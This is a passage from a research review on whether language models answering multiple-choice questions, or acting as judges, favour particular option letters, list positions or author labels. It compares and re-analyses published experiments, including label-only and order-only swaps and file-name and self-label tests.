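The letters seem to account for most of the bias in the first two models and for little of it in llama-30B and falcon-40B. The bias grew in the two Llama-2 models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that label and slot preferences had been partly cancelling each other in those models, as they do for the judge in the worked example earlier. They conclude that slot effects exist but are irregular, and that the label effect is the more salient cause. That is a fair summary of 20 models from 2023, but it doesn't show that any given model's bias comes from labels. Their correction, PriDe, doesn't assume this either, since it removes the combined preference for a letter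 and its usual slot.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, separated the printed label from the form of the reply. They built NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question has four options, also made of random words, with one marked correct at random, so guessing should score about 25%. The prompt contains five worked examples. In each run, the researchers put the correct answer in the same position in all the examples and in the test question. A model can only do better than guessing by noticing that the answer is always "C", or always the third one.

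Thirteen open models took the test in four versions. The printed labels were either letters or identical dashes, and the reply was either a letter or the full text of an option.

| Printed labels | Reply with a letter | Reply with the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Every model averaged at least 40%, some above 95% | 6 of 13 models averaged close to 25% |
| Dashes | Lower than with printed letters, but several models still scored high | 8 of 13 models averaged 25% |

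Changing the form of the reply made more difference than changing the printed label, and changing both worked best. Some of the drop that Zheng and colleagues saw may therefore have occurred because the models no longer had to write a letter. In a judging prompt, the printed label corresponds to the label beside a candidate, and the form of the reply corresponds to the verdict token.

NonsenseQA is limited as evidence about bias because it mostly measures how readily a model copies a pattern from examples, and a judge without examples in its prompt has no such pattern to copy. The test that comes closest to avoiding this problem is on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Nowak and colleagues did not rearrange the examples. Dashes with full-text replies roughly halved the variance in accuracy between placements of the correct answer, and 9 of the 13 models became steadier.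 On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the average variance did not change.

### Moving letters and answers separately

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, kept the letters and moved them independently of the answers. They compared each original prompt with three altered versions. The first reversed the letters and left the answers in place, the second reversed the list but kept each answer with its letter, and the third reversed the answers and left the letters in place. For questions with two options, these are the label-only, order-only and coupled swaps, respectively.

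They measure the fluctuation rate, the share of questions on which altering the prompt changes the model's answer. The label-only and order-only swaps both print the letters in reverse, so the unusual layout alone can't explain a difference between their rates. The table gives the rates, in percent, for MMLU and for Winogrande, a set of sentences with two possible completions.

| Model | MMLU: label-only | MMLU: order-only | MMLU: coupled | Winogrande: label-only | Winogrande: order-only | Winogrande: coupled |
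|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 10.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 15.1 | 45.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.2 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.5 | 66.4 | 74.5 | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 38.9 | 39.2 | 54.7 | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.1 | 49.6 | 42.6 | 96.3 | 20.1 | 100.0 |

For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, moving the answers changed more choices than moving the letters in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, all except PaLM 2 on Winogrande. Zheng and colleagues reported nearly the opposite, and both studies tested GPT-3.5, though in different versions. The two larger Llama-2 models were more sensitive to letters in 9 of 12 combinations, mostly by small margins.

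The Llama-2 results on Winogrande show most clearly why the distinction between labels and positions matters. The 7B model rarely changed its answer when the letters were swapped but almost always did when the list was reversed, so it was choosing by position. The 13B model kept choosing the same letter wherever it appeared, and the 70B model mostly did too. All three averaged below 50% accuracy on questions with two options. They look the same under a coupled swap, with fluctuation rates of 99.6% to 100%.

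The rates on the other tasks are harder to interpret because Wei and colleagues did not repeat identical prompts to see how many answers change on their own. They set the commercial models to temperature 0, but the repeated-run experiments with cloud-based judges showed that this doesn't guarantee stable replies. When the label-only and order-only rates differ by only a point or two, as for Llama-2-13B on MMLU, the difference doesn't establish whether labels or order has the larger influence.

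### A preference for "A" in survey answers

Survey questions have no right answer to counteract a model's bias towards a particular letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put such questions to 43 models. The models tended to choose "A" even when the researchers randomised the order of the answers, according to the paper on *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). Once the researchers adjusted for order and labels, the models' answers were close to uniformly random.

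Randomising the order of the answers rules out their content as the reason for the models' preference. But if the letters stayed in alphabetical order while the answers moved, as is usual, the models may have been choosing the first slot rather than the letter.

Other researchers' findings on exam questions also count against a shared preference for "A". On ARC, most of the models that Wei and colleagues tested chose C more often than it was correct. Lelièvre and colleagues found that models avoided D in their tests, and they contrast this with the preference for A that Zheng and colleagues reported. Didenko and colleagues nevertheless treat it as established that labels matter more than positions, and so repeat the 2023 claim without its qualifications.

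### Evidence from newer models

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, reached the opposite conclusion while studying whether models can pass a Ukrainian examination for judges without seeing the questions, just by picking the option that sounds most like real law. To check that the results didn't depend on the labels, he gave three models only the options for 400 questions, under three sets of labels: the Latin letters A to D, the Cyrillic letters А to Г, and the digits 1 to 4.

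Ovcharov gives the share of replies that chose the first slot for two of the models, and the share that chose the last slot for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Labels | Sonnet 4.6, first slot | Sonnet 4.6, last slot | Amazon Nova Pro, first slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 9.2% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyrillic letters | 9.8% | 47.7% | 14.7% |
| Digits | 9.0% | 31.0% | 18.2% |

With no preference, every figure would be near 25%. Under all three sets of labels, Sonnet avoided the first option to the same degree and favoured the last, though it favoured the last much less with digits. Ovcharov argues that a preference for particular letters should change when the letters do. He describes the bias on his questions as "positional first and token-dependent second".

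The result for digits weakens the second half of that description. Replacing Latin letters with digits lowered the last slot's share by 10.5 points, which is not a minor effect and is about three times what chance would explain with 400 questions. Since the first slot's share stayed the same, the middle two slots must have gained what the last slot lost. The difference between Latin and Cyrillic letters could be noise.

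The first half is plausible but not proven, because all three sets of labels were in their usual order. "A", "А" and "1" are different symbols, but each is the first in its series, so a model that avoided the first symbol of any series would produce the same table as one that avoided the first slot. Printing the digits as 3, 1, 4, 2 would distinguish between these explanations.

Not every recent model strongly prefers one option. When Ovcharov ran 8,128 questions with the text hidden, GPT-5.6 chose the four options almost equally often, from 22% of the time for the least popular to 27% for the most popular. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, chose "A" 92% of the time. Because "A" always came first in that test, the preference could be for the letter or for the first position.

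In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested more recent models on MMLU than anyone else discussed here, but they did not separate the effect of labels from that of position. They placed the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn, always with the letters in alphabetical order, so what they call position bias combines both effects. One of their own examples of it is a preference for the label "(B)".

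Their results still show how large the combined effect is now. They measure the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst placements of the correct answer. The table gives it in percentage points for English questions without worked examples.

| Model | Direct answer | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
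| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning before the answer reduced the spread in four of these six models. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that it did little for gpt-3.5-turbo, whose RStd on MMLU fell from 5.5 to 4.5. The improvement was not reliable in other languages. With the same step-by-step prompt, the spread was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. DeepSeek-V3.2 became even steadier in its thinking mode, which writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. Since label and slot effects can cancel, a small spread doesn't prove that both are small.

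*PageRecall* (2026), which tests how well models answer questions about scientific papers, acknowledges the same ambiguity. The system chose "D" too often, but "D" was always the last option, so either the label or the position could explain the bias. The developers moved the option texts between the lettered slots in three arrangements and took a majority vote. This changed four answers on the test set and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%.

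### Why the studies disagree

Zheng and colleagues measured whether errors lean toward particular letters, while Wei and colleagues counted how many answers change. These measures can give very different results. For example, a model might ignore the content of two-option questions and always take the upper option on half of them and the lower option on the other half. Reversing the list would change every answer, so its fluctuation rate would be 100%. If the right answers were evenly spread, its recall would be 50% for both letters and its RStd would be zero. GPT-3.5 could be a milder case, favoring different slots on different questions. Slots would then change many answers without producing a consistent lean, and both studies' findings would be correct.

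**Different forms of reply.** The evidence that slots had little effect on gpt-3.5-turbo came from prompts without letters, where the model wrote out its answer. Wei and colleagues found a larger slot effect in prompts that kept the letters. Part of the slot effect may arise when a model converts its choice into a letter, for example because it tracks options by their place in the list and associates "A" with the first one. This would explain both results, but nobody has tested it directly on GPT-3.5. The results on NonsenseQA show that the form of the reply can matter more than the printed labels.

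The choice of models explains only some of the disagreement. Both studies included the chat versions of Llama-2, and their results broadly agree for the 13B version but not for the 7B version. Removing the letters cut the 13B version's RStd on MMLU from 14.3 to 2.9, and its answers on Winogrande followed the letter. Removing the letters cut the 7B version's RStd from 13.5 to 5.7, which suggests that labels caused most of the bias, but reversing the list changed more of its answers than exchanging the letters did on five of six tasks.

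Preferences for a particular letter or slot also affect answers more when the questions are harder for the model. When Wei and colleagues compared the 57 subjects of MMLU, they found that the larger models changed their answers more often in the subjects where they were less accurate. The pattern is similar across tasks. A label-only swap changed 5.0% of PaLM 2's answers on ARC, where its accuracy was about 82%, and 36.2% on the mathematics set MathQA, where its accuracy was about 31%.

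Hiding the questions, as Ovcharov did, or replacing them with random words leaves a model almost no content to base its answer on. Such tests show clearly what the model falls back on, but they exaggerate how often this decides its answer to an ordinary question. The relative influence of label and position may also differ between these tests and ordinary questions.

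## Do judges change their verdicts when only the labels change?

Some judges do, but researchers have tested very few. In 2023, Claude-v1 went from favouring the first answer to favouring the second when researchers renamed the candidates. In 2026, a small judge based on Llama-3.1-8B changed between 8% and 37% of its verdicts, depending on the benchmark, when researchers swapped only the letters. Other experiments that seem to address the question either label the possible verdicts instead of the candidates, or move the labels and the answers together.

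### The rename test

The earliest direct test is a small part of the MT-Bench study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. It uses the 80 pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers described earlier. The judges compared every pair in both orders under each of two prompts. The default prompt calls the candidates "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and the "rename" prompt changes those names. The aim was to find out whether judges favored certain positions or certain names.

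The paper doesn't include the renamed prompt or the new names. The researchers may have swapped the two names, so that "Assistant B" came first, or replaced both. They concluded that Claude-v1 favours "Assistant A", which follows most directly if they swapped the names. In the table, the three shares for a prompt add up to less than 100% where some verdicts were unreadable.

| Judge | Consistent: default | Consistent: renamed | Favoured first answer: default | Favoured first answer: renamed | Favoured second answer: default | Favoured second answer: renamed |
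|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 56.2% | 75.0% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 51.2% | 50.0% | 38.8% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 66.2% | 30.0% | 28.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Under the default prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 60 of the 80 pairs and the second on none. After the renaming, it favoured the first on 9 and the second on 23. Both tests used the same answers and showed each pair in both orders, so the names must have caused the change. If "Assistant A" was now the second answer, Claude-v1's preference had moved with the name. The researchers didn't repeat identical prompts to measure noise, but noise is very unlikely to have caused such a large, one-sided change.

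Assuming that the names were exchanged, we can also use the table to estimate roughly how much the slot and the name each contributed. A judge's lean is the percentage of pairs on which it favoured the first answer minus the percentage on which it favoured the second. The default prompt puts "Assistant A" first, so the lean is the slot effect plus the name effect. With the names exchanged, the lean is the slot effect minus the name effect. The slot effect is therefore half the sum of the two leans, and the name effect is half their difference. The calculation below includes Vicuna-13B, an open model that the researchers tested separately.

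| Judge | Lean, default | Lean, renamed | Slot effect | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 75 points | −18 points | 29 points | 46 points |
| Vicuna-13B | 45 points | −28 points | 9 points | 36 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 49 points | 33 points | 41 points | 8 points |
| GPT-4 | 25 points | 24 points | 24 points | 1 point |

By this measure, Claude-v1 and Vicuna-13B responded mostly to the label, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly to position. All four had favored the first answer under the default prompt. Vicuna-13B's figures are the least reliable, because 18 of its 80 results were unreadable under the default prompt and 25 under the renamed one. GPT-4's results under the two prompts differ by only one pair.

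Claude-v1's consistency more than doubled after the renaming, but the judge may have been just as biased as before. Its preferences for the first slot and for the name "Assistant A" had favored the same answer. After the renaming, they favored different answers and partly cancelled out. An evaluator who compared the two prompts by consistency alone would have chosen the renamed one and concluded that it had removed most of the bias.

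The judges gave their verdicts as "A", "B" or "C", so a preference for "Assistant A" could also be a preference for writing "A". Another result suggests that Claude-v1's preference didn't depend on writing the letter. When the prompt asked it to score each answer instead of choosing between them, it favoured the first answer on 80% of pairs and the second on none. But the researchers didn't rename the assistants in that prompt, so this preference could come from the answer's position instead of its label.

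Telling the judge to ignore names seems to have made little difference. The default prompt included that instruction, while a shorter prompt omitted the warnings about bias and the request for an explanation. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75% of pairs with either prompt.

### Exchanging only the letters

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a judge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the same verdict under coupled swaps, then tested it with all three kinds of swap. The judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a letter, and ran at temperature 0. The table shows its consistency.

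| Benchmark | Label-only swap | Order-only swap | Coupled swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 79.0% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8% | 66.9% | 87.2% |

Swapping the answers' letter labels changed the verdict on 7.8% of pairs in MT-Bench, 12.5% in RewardBench, 21.0% in JudgeBench and 37.2% in PreferenceBench. Moving the answers changed more verdicts than swapping the labels on every benchmark except PreferenceBench. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues conclude that the bias that remained after training was often more about position than labels, but that this depended on the dataset.

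The gap is widest on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively more correct. The judge was right only slightly more often than chance there (55.0% in the order-only test), so it had little preference for the better answer to counteract a bias. When the answers swapped places, it chose the same answer on 45.5% of pairs, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, which suggests that it often chose by position. When only the letters changed, it chose the same answer on 79.0% of pairs. It was right under both sets of letters on 45.8% of pairs, but right in both orders on only 27.7%. The second prompt in each test has "B" on top, so that unusual layout can't by itself explain the difference.

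On MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, the number of verdicts changed by the coupled swap falls between the numbers for the other two swaps. If a judge's label and slot preferences favoured the same answer, the coupled swap should change the most verdicts, because it reverses both preferences at once. The two preferences may instead partly offset each other, as one might expect after training that rewards consistency only under coupled swaps. The evidence for this offset is weak on RewardBench, where the order-only and coupled figures differ by less than a point. A layout effect could also lower the order-only figure.

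These changes barely affect accuracy. On MT-Bench, accuracy was 76.7% in the label-only test, 77.4% in the order-only test and 77.6% in the coupled test. The judge changed one verdict in 13 when the letters changed, but about as many verdicts went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. An evaluator who compared only the accuracy of two labelling schemes would have seen no label effect, even though the letters could decide the winner for an individual pair of answers.

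#### The exception of PreferenceBench

On PreferenceBench, consistency fell from 87.2% under coupled swaps to 62.8% and 66.9% in the other two tests, and accuracy fell from 86.2% to about 75%. Each test averages the usual prompt with an altered one, so these figures understate how badly the judge did when "B" came first. If it was right on about 86% of the usual prompts, it must have been right on only 62% to 64% of the altered ones.

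The layout effect suggested earlier could produce these numbers. If the judge picked the better answer as often as usual but wrote the wrong letter on three in ten of the prompts that have "B" on top, it would be right on about 64% of those prompts. Its consistency in the two tests would be between 65% and 70%, close to what the researchers measured.

This explanation doesn't fit the other three benchmarks well. On MT-Bench, the same judge was consistent on 92.2% of pairs when the letters changed, so few of its verdicts could have been slips. The researchers attribute the PreferenceBench result to training the judge only on coupled swaps, but the judge they tested on MT-Bench was also trained only on coupled swaps. Opposing preferences for a letter and a slot also remain possible, because the published scores don't show which letter or slot the judge favoured when it was wrong.

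#### How far the result carries

The judge had already been trained for consistency on pairs for which the untrained model had given contradictory verdicts. This training reduced its RStd on MT-Bench under coupled swaps from 36.4 percentage points to 1.9. With two candidates, an RStd of 36.4 points means that recall was about 73 points higher under one letter than the other. There are no label-only or order-only figures for the untrained model, so its bias could have come almost entirely from the letters, almost entirely from the slots, or from both.

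The decomposition also covers only one model. The results table doesn't name it, but the coupled scores are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for the trained Llama-3.1-8B. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also trained two larger or newer judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, but report only coupled swaps for them.

The paper's JudgeBench figures for coupled swaps are also doubtful. When a judge must pick one of two answers and its verdict on a pair changes, exactly one of its two verdicts is correct. Accuracy should therefore equal the share of pairs it got right both times plus half the share on which it was inconsistent. Here the rule gives 53.3%, but the paper reports 57.1%, so at least one of the three figures (accuracy, share right both times, share inconsistent) must be wrong. All the other judging scores satisfy the rule, including the label-only and order-only figures for JudgeBench,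 and the contrast between those two doesn't depend on the coupled result.

### Labels on the verdicts instead of the candidates

Judges also sort single items into categories. The letters then label the possible verdicts, such as "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", rather than competing answers, so a preference for a letter favours a verdict. Tests of this kind of judging can show that a judge prefers a certain letter, but not how strongly that letter would affect a comparison of two long answers.

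Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, came across the problem while preparing a different experiment. They asked the 7B chat version of Llama 2 whether each of 10,000 film review snippets was positive or negative. Half were positive and half were negative. The prompt ended with an open bracket so that the next token would be "A" or "B", and they compared the model's scores for those two tokens. The model classified every positive snippet correctly but only 15% of the negative ones.

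"Positive" was labeled "B" and listed last, so a judge might have favored it because of the verdict, its position or its letter. Papadatos and Freedman tried all four combinations of letter and position.

| Upper option | Lower option | Verdict the model leaned toward |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Negative | (B) Positive | Positive |
| (A) Positive | (B) Negative | Negative |
| (B) Positive | (A) Negative | Positive |
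| (B) Negative | (A) Positive | Negative |

The preferred verdict and the preferred slot both varied, but the preferred letter was always "B". The first two rows alone would have suggested a preference for the last option, and Papadatos and Freedman say they initially read them that way. They describe the step from the first row to the second as switching the labels, but the two categories also change places, so it is a coupled swap in the terms used here.

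The model was less confident when "B" was on top, giving fewer scores near 0 or 1. Papadatos and Freedman suspect that the unusual layout confused it. A preference for the last option, if weaker than the preference for "B", would have a similar result, because it would add to the preference for "B" when "B" was at the bottom and work against it when "B" was on top.

They then replaced the letters with "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". The model now classified 75% of positive snippets and 96% of negative ones correctly, raising the average from 58% to about 86%. They conclude that this seems to have removed the bias. It did remove most of it, but a gap of 21 points remains in the opposite direction. Each new letter is also the initial of its category, which may make it easier for the model to match letter and meaning.

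#### Changing the whole set of labels

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested more recent models. Its engineer Padolsey reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that eight models choosing between "Response A" and "Response B" picked "Response B" about 61% of the time. The wider project covered about a dozen models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the label style, for instance from "Response A" to "(A)", could shift the preference by 5 to 10 percentage points or more. Labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123" or a decorative symbol, reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points, but a noticeable preference often remained.

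These tests of candidate labels are good evidence that the choice of labels affects the size of the bias. They don't show how much of the original 61% was due to the letter "B", because Padolsey replaced whole sets of labels and doesn't describe any test that swapped "A" and "B". If the reduction of 4 to 7 points applies to the average of 61%, replacing the letters removed between about a third and two thirds of the excess over an even split. The rest could be a preference for the second slot or for one of the new labels. Padolsey gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these comparisons.

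Telling judges to avoid position bias sometimes made their choices less balanced. With labels such as "(A)" and "(B)", the instruction raised the preference for the second option by more than 5 points. In one set-up that had been more balanced, judges given the instruction chose "A" only 26.6% of the time. The same instruction had different effects with other labels.

Padolsey also compared rating scales. Judges rated the same item for sexism on a scale from 1 to 5 and on a scale from A to E, with A meaning high sexism. The averages were 1.68 and 3.17, a large difference for what should be the same judgment. But the order of the ratings may have changed along with the symbols. The most severe rating comes first on the letter scale and usually last on a number scale, so a judge that favoured the first option would give harsher ratings with letters. Padolsey also notes that models tend to assume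 higher numbers are better, which can lead them to understate a negative trait on a rising scale.

#### Moving the options but keeping their numbers

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* separates position from label more cleanly for rating scales, though it isolates the effect of position, not of the label. In the ten balanced orderings described earlier, each description kept its number and every score appeared equally often in every position, so a preference for the number 5 could not be mistaken for a preference for the last position. Without a position effect, a judge would choose each position 20% of the time.

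| Judge | First place, SummEval | Last place, SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Gemma-3-27B chose the last-listed score almost three times as often as the first, while GPT-OSS-20B leaned toward the first. Labels can't explain these position effects. The experiment does not test how these judges would respond if the numbers moved and the descriptions stayed in place.

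### What recent studies still leave coupled

Studies of current judges still rely on the coupled swap, which changes a candidate's position and label together. In October 2026, Ba and colleagues published a study of how verdicts respond to changes in the prompt. They asked five open models, including Qwen3-30B and Llama 4 Scout, to judge each pair from two benchmarks in both orders, under three versions of the grading instructions. The answer on top was always labeled "Response A", so their category of order sensitivity includes any sensitivity to the letters.

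In one of Ba and colleagues' examples, from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, every judge on the panel chose the same wrong answer. The estimated sensitivity of the verdict to the swap was among the highest in the data, which correctly marked it as risky. It is unknown whether the judges were following the first slot or the letter "A". Ba and colleagues could easily have tested this on the two benchmarks where they ran their own judges, because they recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B". They could have estimated the label effect by adding a second set of prompts with "Response B" printed on top, which would have doubled the number of judgments per item from 30 to 60.

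*The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a coupled swap to split judges' ratings into a preference for the candidate and what it calls slot bias. Three judges compared candidates with a fixed reference answer on a five-step scale from "A much better" (+2) to "B much better" (−2), and the researchers reversed the order for a sample of 500 comparisons per judge. DeepSeek had a slot bias of −0.33, a small lean toward "Response B", and Qwen's was similar. Nemotron's verdicts were dominated by a strong lean toward "Response A". The swap changed each candidate's label along with its position, so slot bias includes any label effect, and Nemotron's lean may reflect a preference for the letter "A".

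The same applies to the estimates in *BayesJudge*, which summarise the coupled swaps on SummEval described earlier. Claude-Haiku-4.5 scored −2.35, GPT-4o-mini −0.57 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash −0.11, where zero means no lean and negative scores mean a lean toward the second answer. The researchers treat these scores as position effects.

Hiring experiments may also provide evidence, because a model chooses between two applicants much as a judge chooses between two answers. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study by Rozado, who tested 22 models across 70 professions for gender and positional biases and found that nearly all favoured women. Gender is a meaningful cue, so this finding is weak evidence about the effect of arbitrary labels. Comparisons of résumés headed "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" would be more relevant, but only if "Candidate A" came second in some of them.

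There is no known published label-only test of any current flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as a judge. There is also none for Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although coupled results for those three are public. Such tests may exist, since researchers describe them under many names and sometimes report them only in a table in a paper on another subject, as Zheng, Yuan and colleagues did. Until one is found, the size of the label effect in these judges is unknown.

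## What happens when the identifier carries meaning, such as a name or a file name?

Tests of current judges with arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" are missing, but researchers have tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with identifiers that give information about who wrote a text, such as a person's name, a model's name or a file name. Most of these judges scored the same text differently under different names. Such effects are harder to interpret than a preference for "A", because a name can be a reason to expect better or worse work.

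### When a label can be evidence

A preference for "A" over "B" cannot reflect evidence about quality, but a reaction to the words "written by an expert" might. A judge that cannot fully assess an answer by reading it could reasonably combine its own impression, $x$, with the average quality of work from that source, $\mu$:

$$\hat q = wx + (1-w)\mu,$$

where $w$ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the judge puts on its own reading. Suppose $w$ is 0.8 and the judge expects an average quality of 7 from experts and 5 from unknown writers. Relabelling an answer then moves the judge's estimate by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. For "A" and "B" the two averages are equal, so the estimate should not move at all, however hard the answer is to assess.

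An evaluator may still want the judge to ignore a model's name even when the name is accurate. If the aim is to find out which model writes better, a judge that adds marks for reputation produces scores that partly reflect its prior associations with the name instead of the quality of the writing.

Most experiments use invented labels, so they measure how strongly a judge reacts to a label but not whether the reaction would be a mistake if the label were true. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) told GPT-4o that one of two answers dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. On questions from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, it chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. Distrusting a scientific explanation from 1950 is sensible if the date is true. Preferring a short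 story because it is newer is harder to defend, but GPT-4o chose the first story 77% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 61% when it was labelled 1950.

The line between arbitrary and informative labels isn't sharp. A file name ending in "_v2" hints at a revision, and even "Alice" and "Bob", which *CalibraEval* uses as labels, might suggest something about the writers.

Names are easier than letters to separate from position. "Human" and "LLM" (large language model) have no usual order, so swapping them doesn't create an odd layout, as printing "B" above "A" does. Marioriyad and colleagues kept the answers and their numbers in place and swapped only the sentences about their source, so the labels changed but the positions didn't. Other researchers show the judge one text at a time, so there is no position to favour.

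### One text under several file names

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used four of his own unpublished texts: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an answer to an economics exam question and part of a popular book. Three judges scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. The file name was either the neutral "Document.md" or one that attributed the text to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge scored every combination of text and file name 152 times, for a total of 10,944 scores. Popov preregistered the study, filing his hypotheses and planned tests before collecting the data.

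He reports differences between groups of labels. Rearranging these gives the average effect of each label in points, compared with "Document.md":

| Judge | "Sergey" | "Chen" | Its own company's model | Rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

All three judges gave higher scores to texts under a person's name than to the same texts under the neutral name. Only Argon favoured its own company's model over the rivals, and only slightly. These effects are small on a ten-point scale, though the scores only ranged from 2.5 to 6.8. They are also smaller than the variation between identical calls, which the 152 repetitions average out.

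The effects on individual texts can be much larger than the averages. Sonnet scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but scored the book extract 0.56 points lower. Argon's scores were only 0.05 points higher on average under "Sergey" than under "Chen", but they were 0.35 points higher on the book extract and 0.24 points lower on the exam answer.

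#### Persistent and context-dependent bias

Popov therefore splits the bias into two parts. In symbols, the average score of text $d$ under label $l$ is

$$y_{dl} = q_d + p_l + c_{dl},$$

where $q_d$ is the text's score averaged over labels. The persistent bias $p_l$ is the same for every text, and the context-dependent bias $c_{dl}$ is the extra effect of that label on that text. The persistent share is the variance of $p$ divided by the combined variance of $p$ and $c$. For Sol, the two standard deviations are about 0.07 and 0.06, so the share is roughly 0.0049 / (0.0049 + 0.0036), or 58%. Popov's own figure, from unrounded values, is 57%.

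Four texts are too few to estimate this share well. Popov preregistered a second study with 90 texts, one by each of three models for each of 30 briefs. The same judges scored each text 12 times under each of eight file names. The table shows the persistent share in both studies, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Judge | Four human-written texts | 90 model-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% (51–95%) | 64% (59–70%) |
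| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% (10–88%) | 18% (13–26%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% (53–92%) | 63% (58–69%) |

The close match between the columns is weak evidence, because the calculation method Popov registered for the second study gives 43%, −7.5% and 50% on the four human-written texts, and a true share can't be negative. On the 90 texts, the two methods agree to within one point, so those figures are more reliable. They imply that subtracting each label's average effect from Sonnet's scores would remove less than a fifth of the variance that the labels cause.

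Even a sensible judge might react to an author's name on one text and not on another, since an author can be an expert on chess and know nothing about economics. But it is hard to see what knowledge about Claude would justify Sonnet's opposite reactions to its name.

A file name's effect may also depend on the software that passes the file to the judge. Popov pasted the file names into the prompt because the service he used to reach the models removes the names of uploaded files. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, Claude's name raised Sonnet's average from 3.56 to 4.25 through that service. When another Claude model passed the text to Sonnet, the averages with and without Claude's name were almost equal (5.58 and 5.57). With uploaded files, Claude's name lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. The follow-up used only one text and one judge.

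### A judge's own work and the label "your own"

A judge that sees a model's name may react to the model's reputation, to the idea that the work is its own, or to the style of the text. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own and one another's blog posts with no names, true names and false names. Gemini chose its own posts as the best 45% of the time without names, 11% under the name "Gemini" and 51% under the name "Claude". That 40-point difference between names is large for the same posts, but the experiment covered only ten blog titles. Because the labels were real model names, the experiment can't separate a judge's attitude to itself from its opinion of a brand.

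Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed both the brand names and the writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose the 20 most useful ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, 30 times per model. The models wrote nothing, so their selections contained no writing style. A simple classifier still identified the right model from its selections 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

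All ten models then scored the selections on four seven-point scales without knowing their source. Most gave their own selections higher scores on average, but some selections were better and some judges gave higher scores overall. After the researchers controlled for these differences and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, judges scored their own selections 0.003 points higher. With those two judges included, the difference was 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed the effect to vary between judges.

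For the label test, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally. They showed each selection to the judge twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. The "your own" label raised the score by 0.43 points, while the true source made a difference of only 0.02. Pairing selections with similar scores partly explains the 0.02 figure, so the test without labels is better evidence that judges did not favour their own work.

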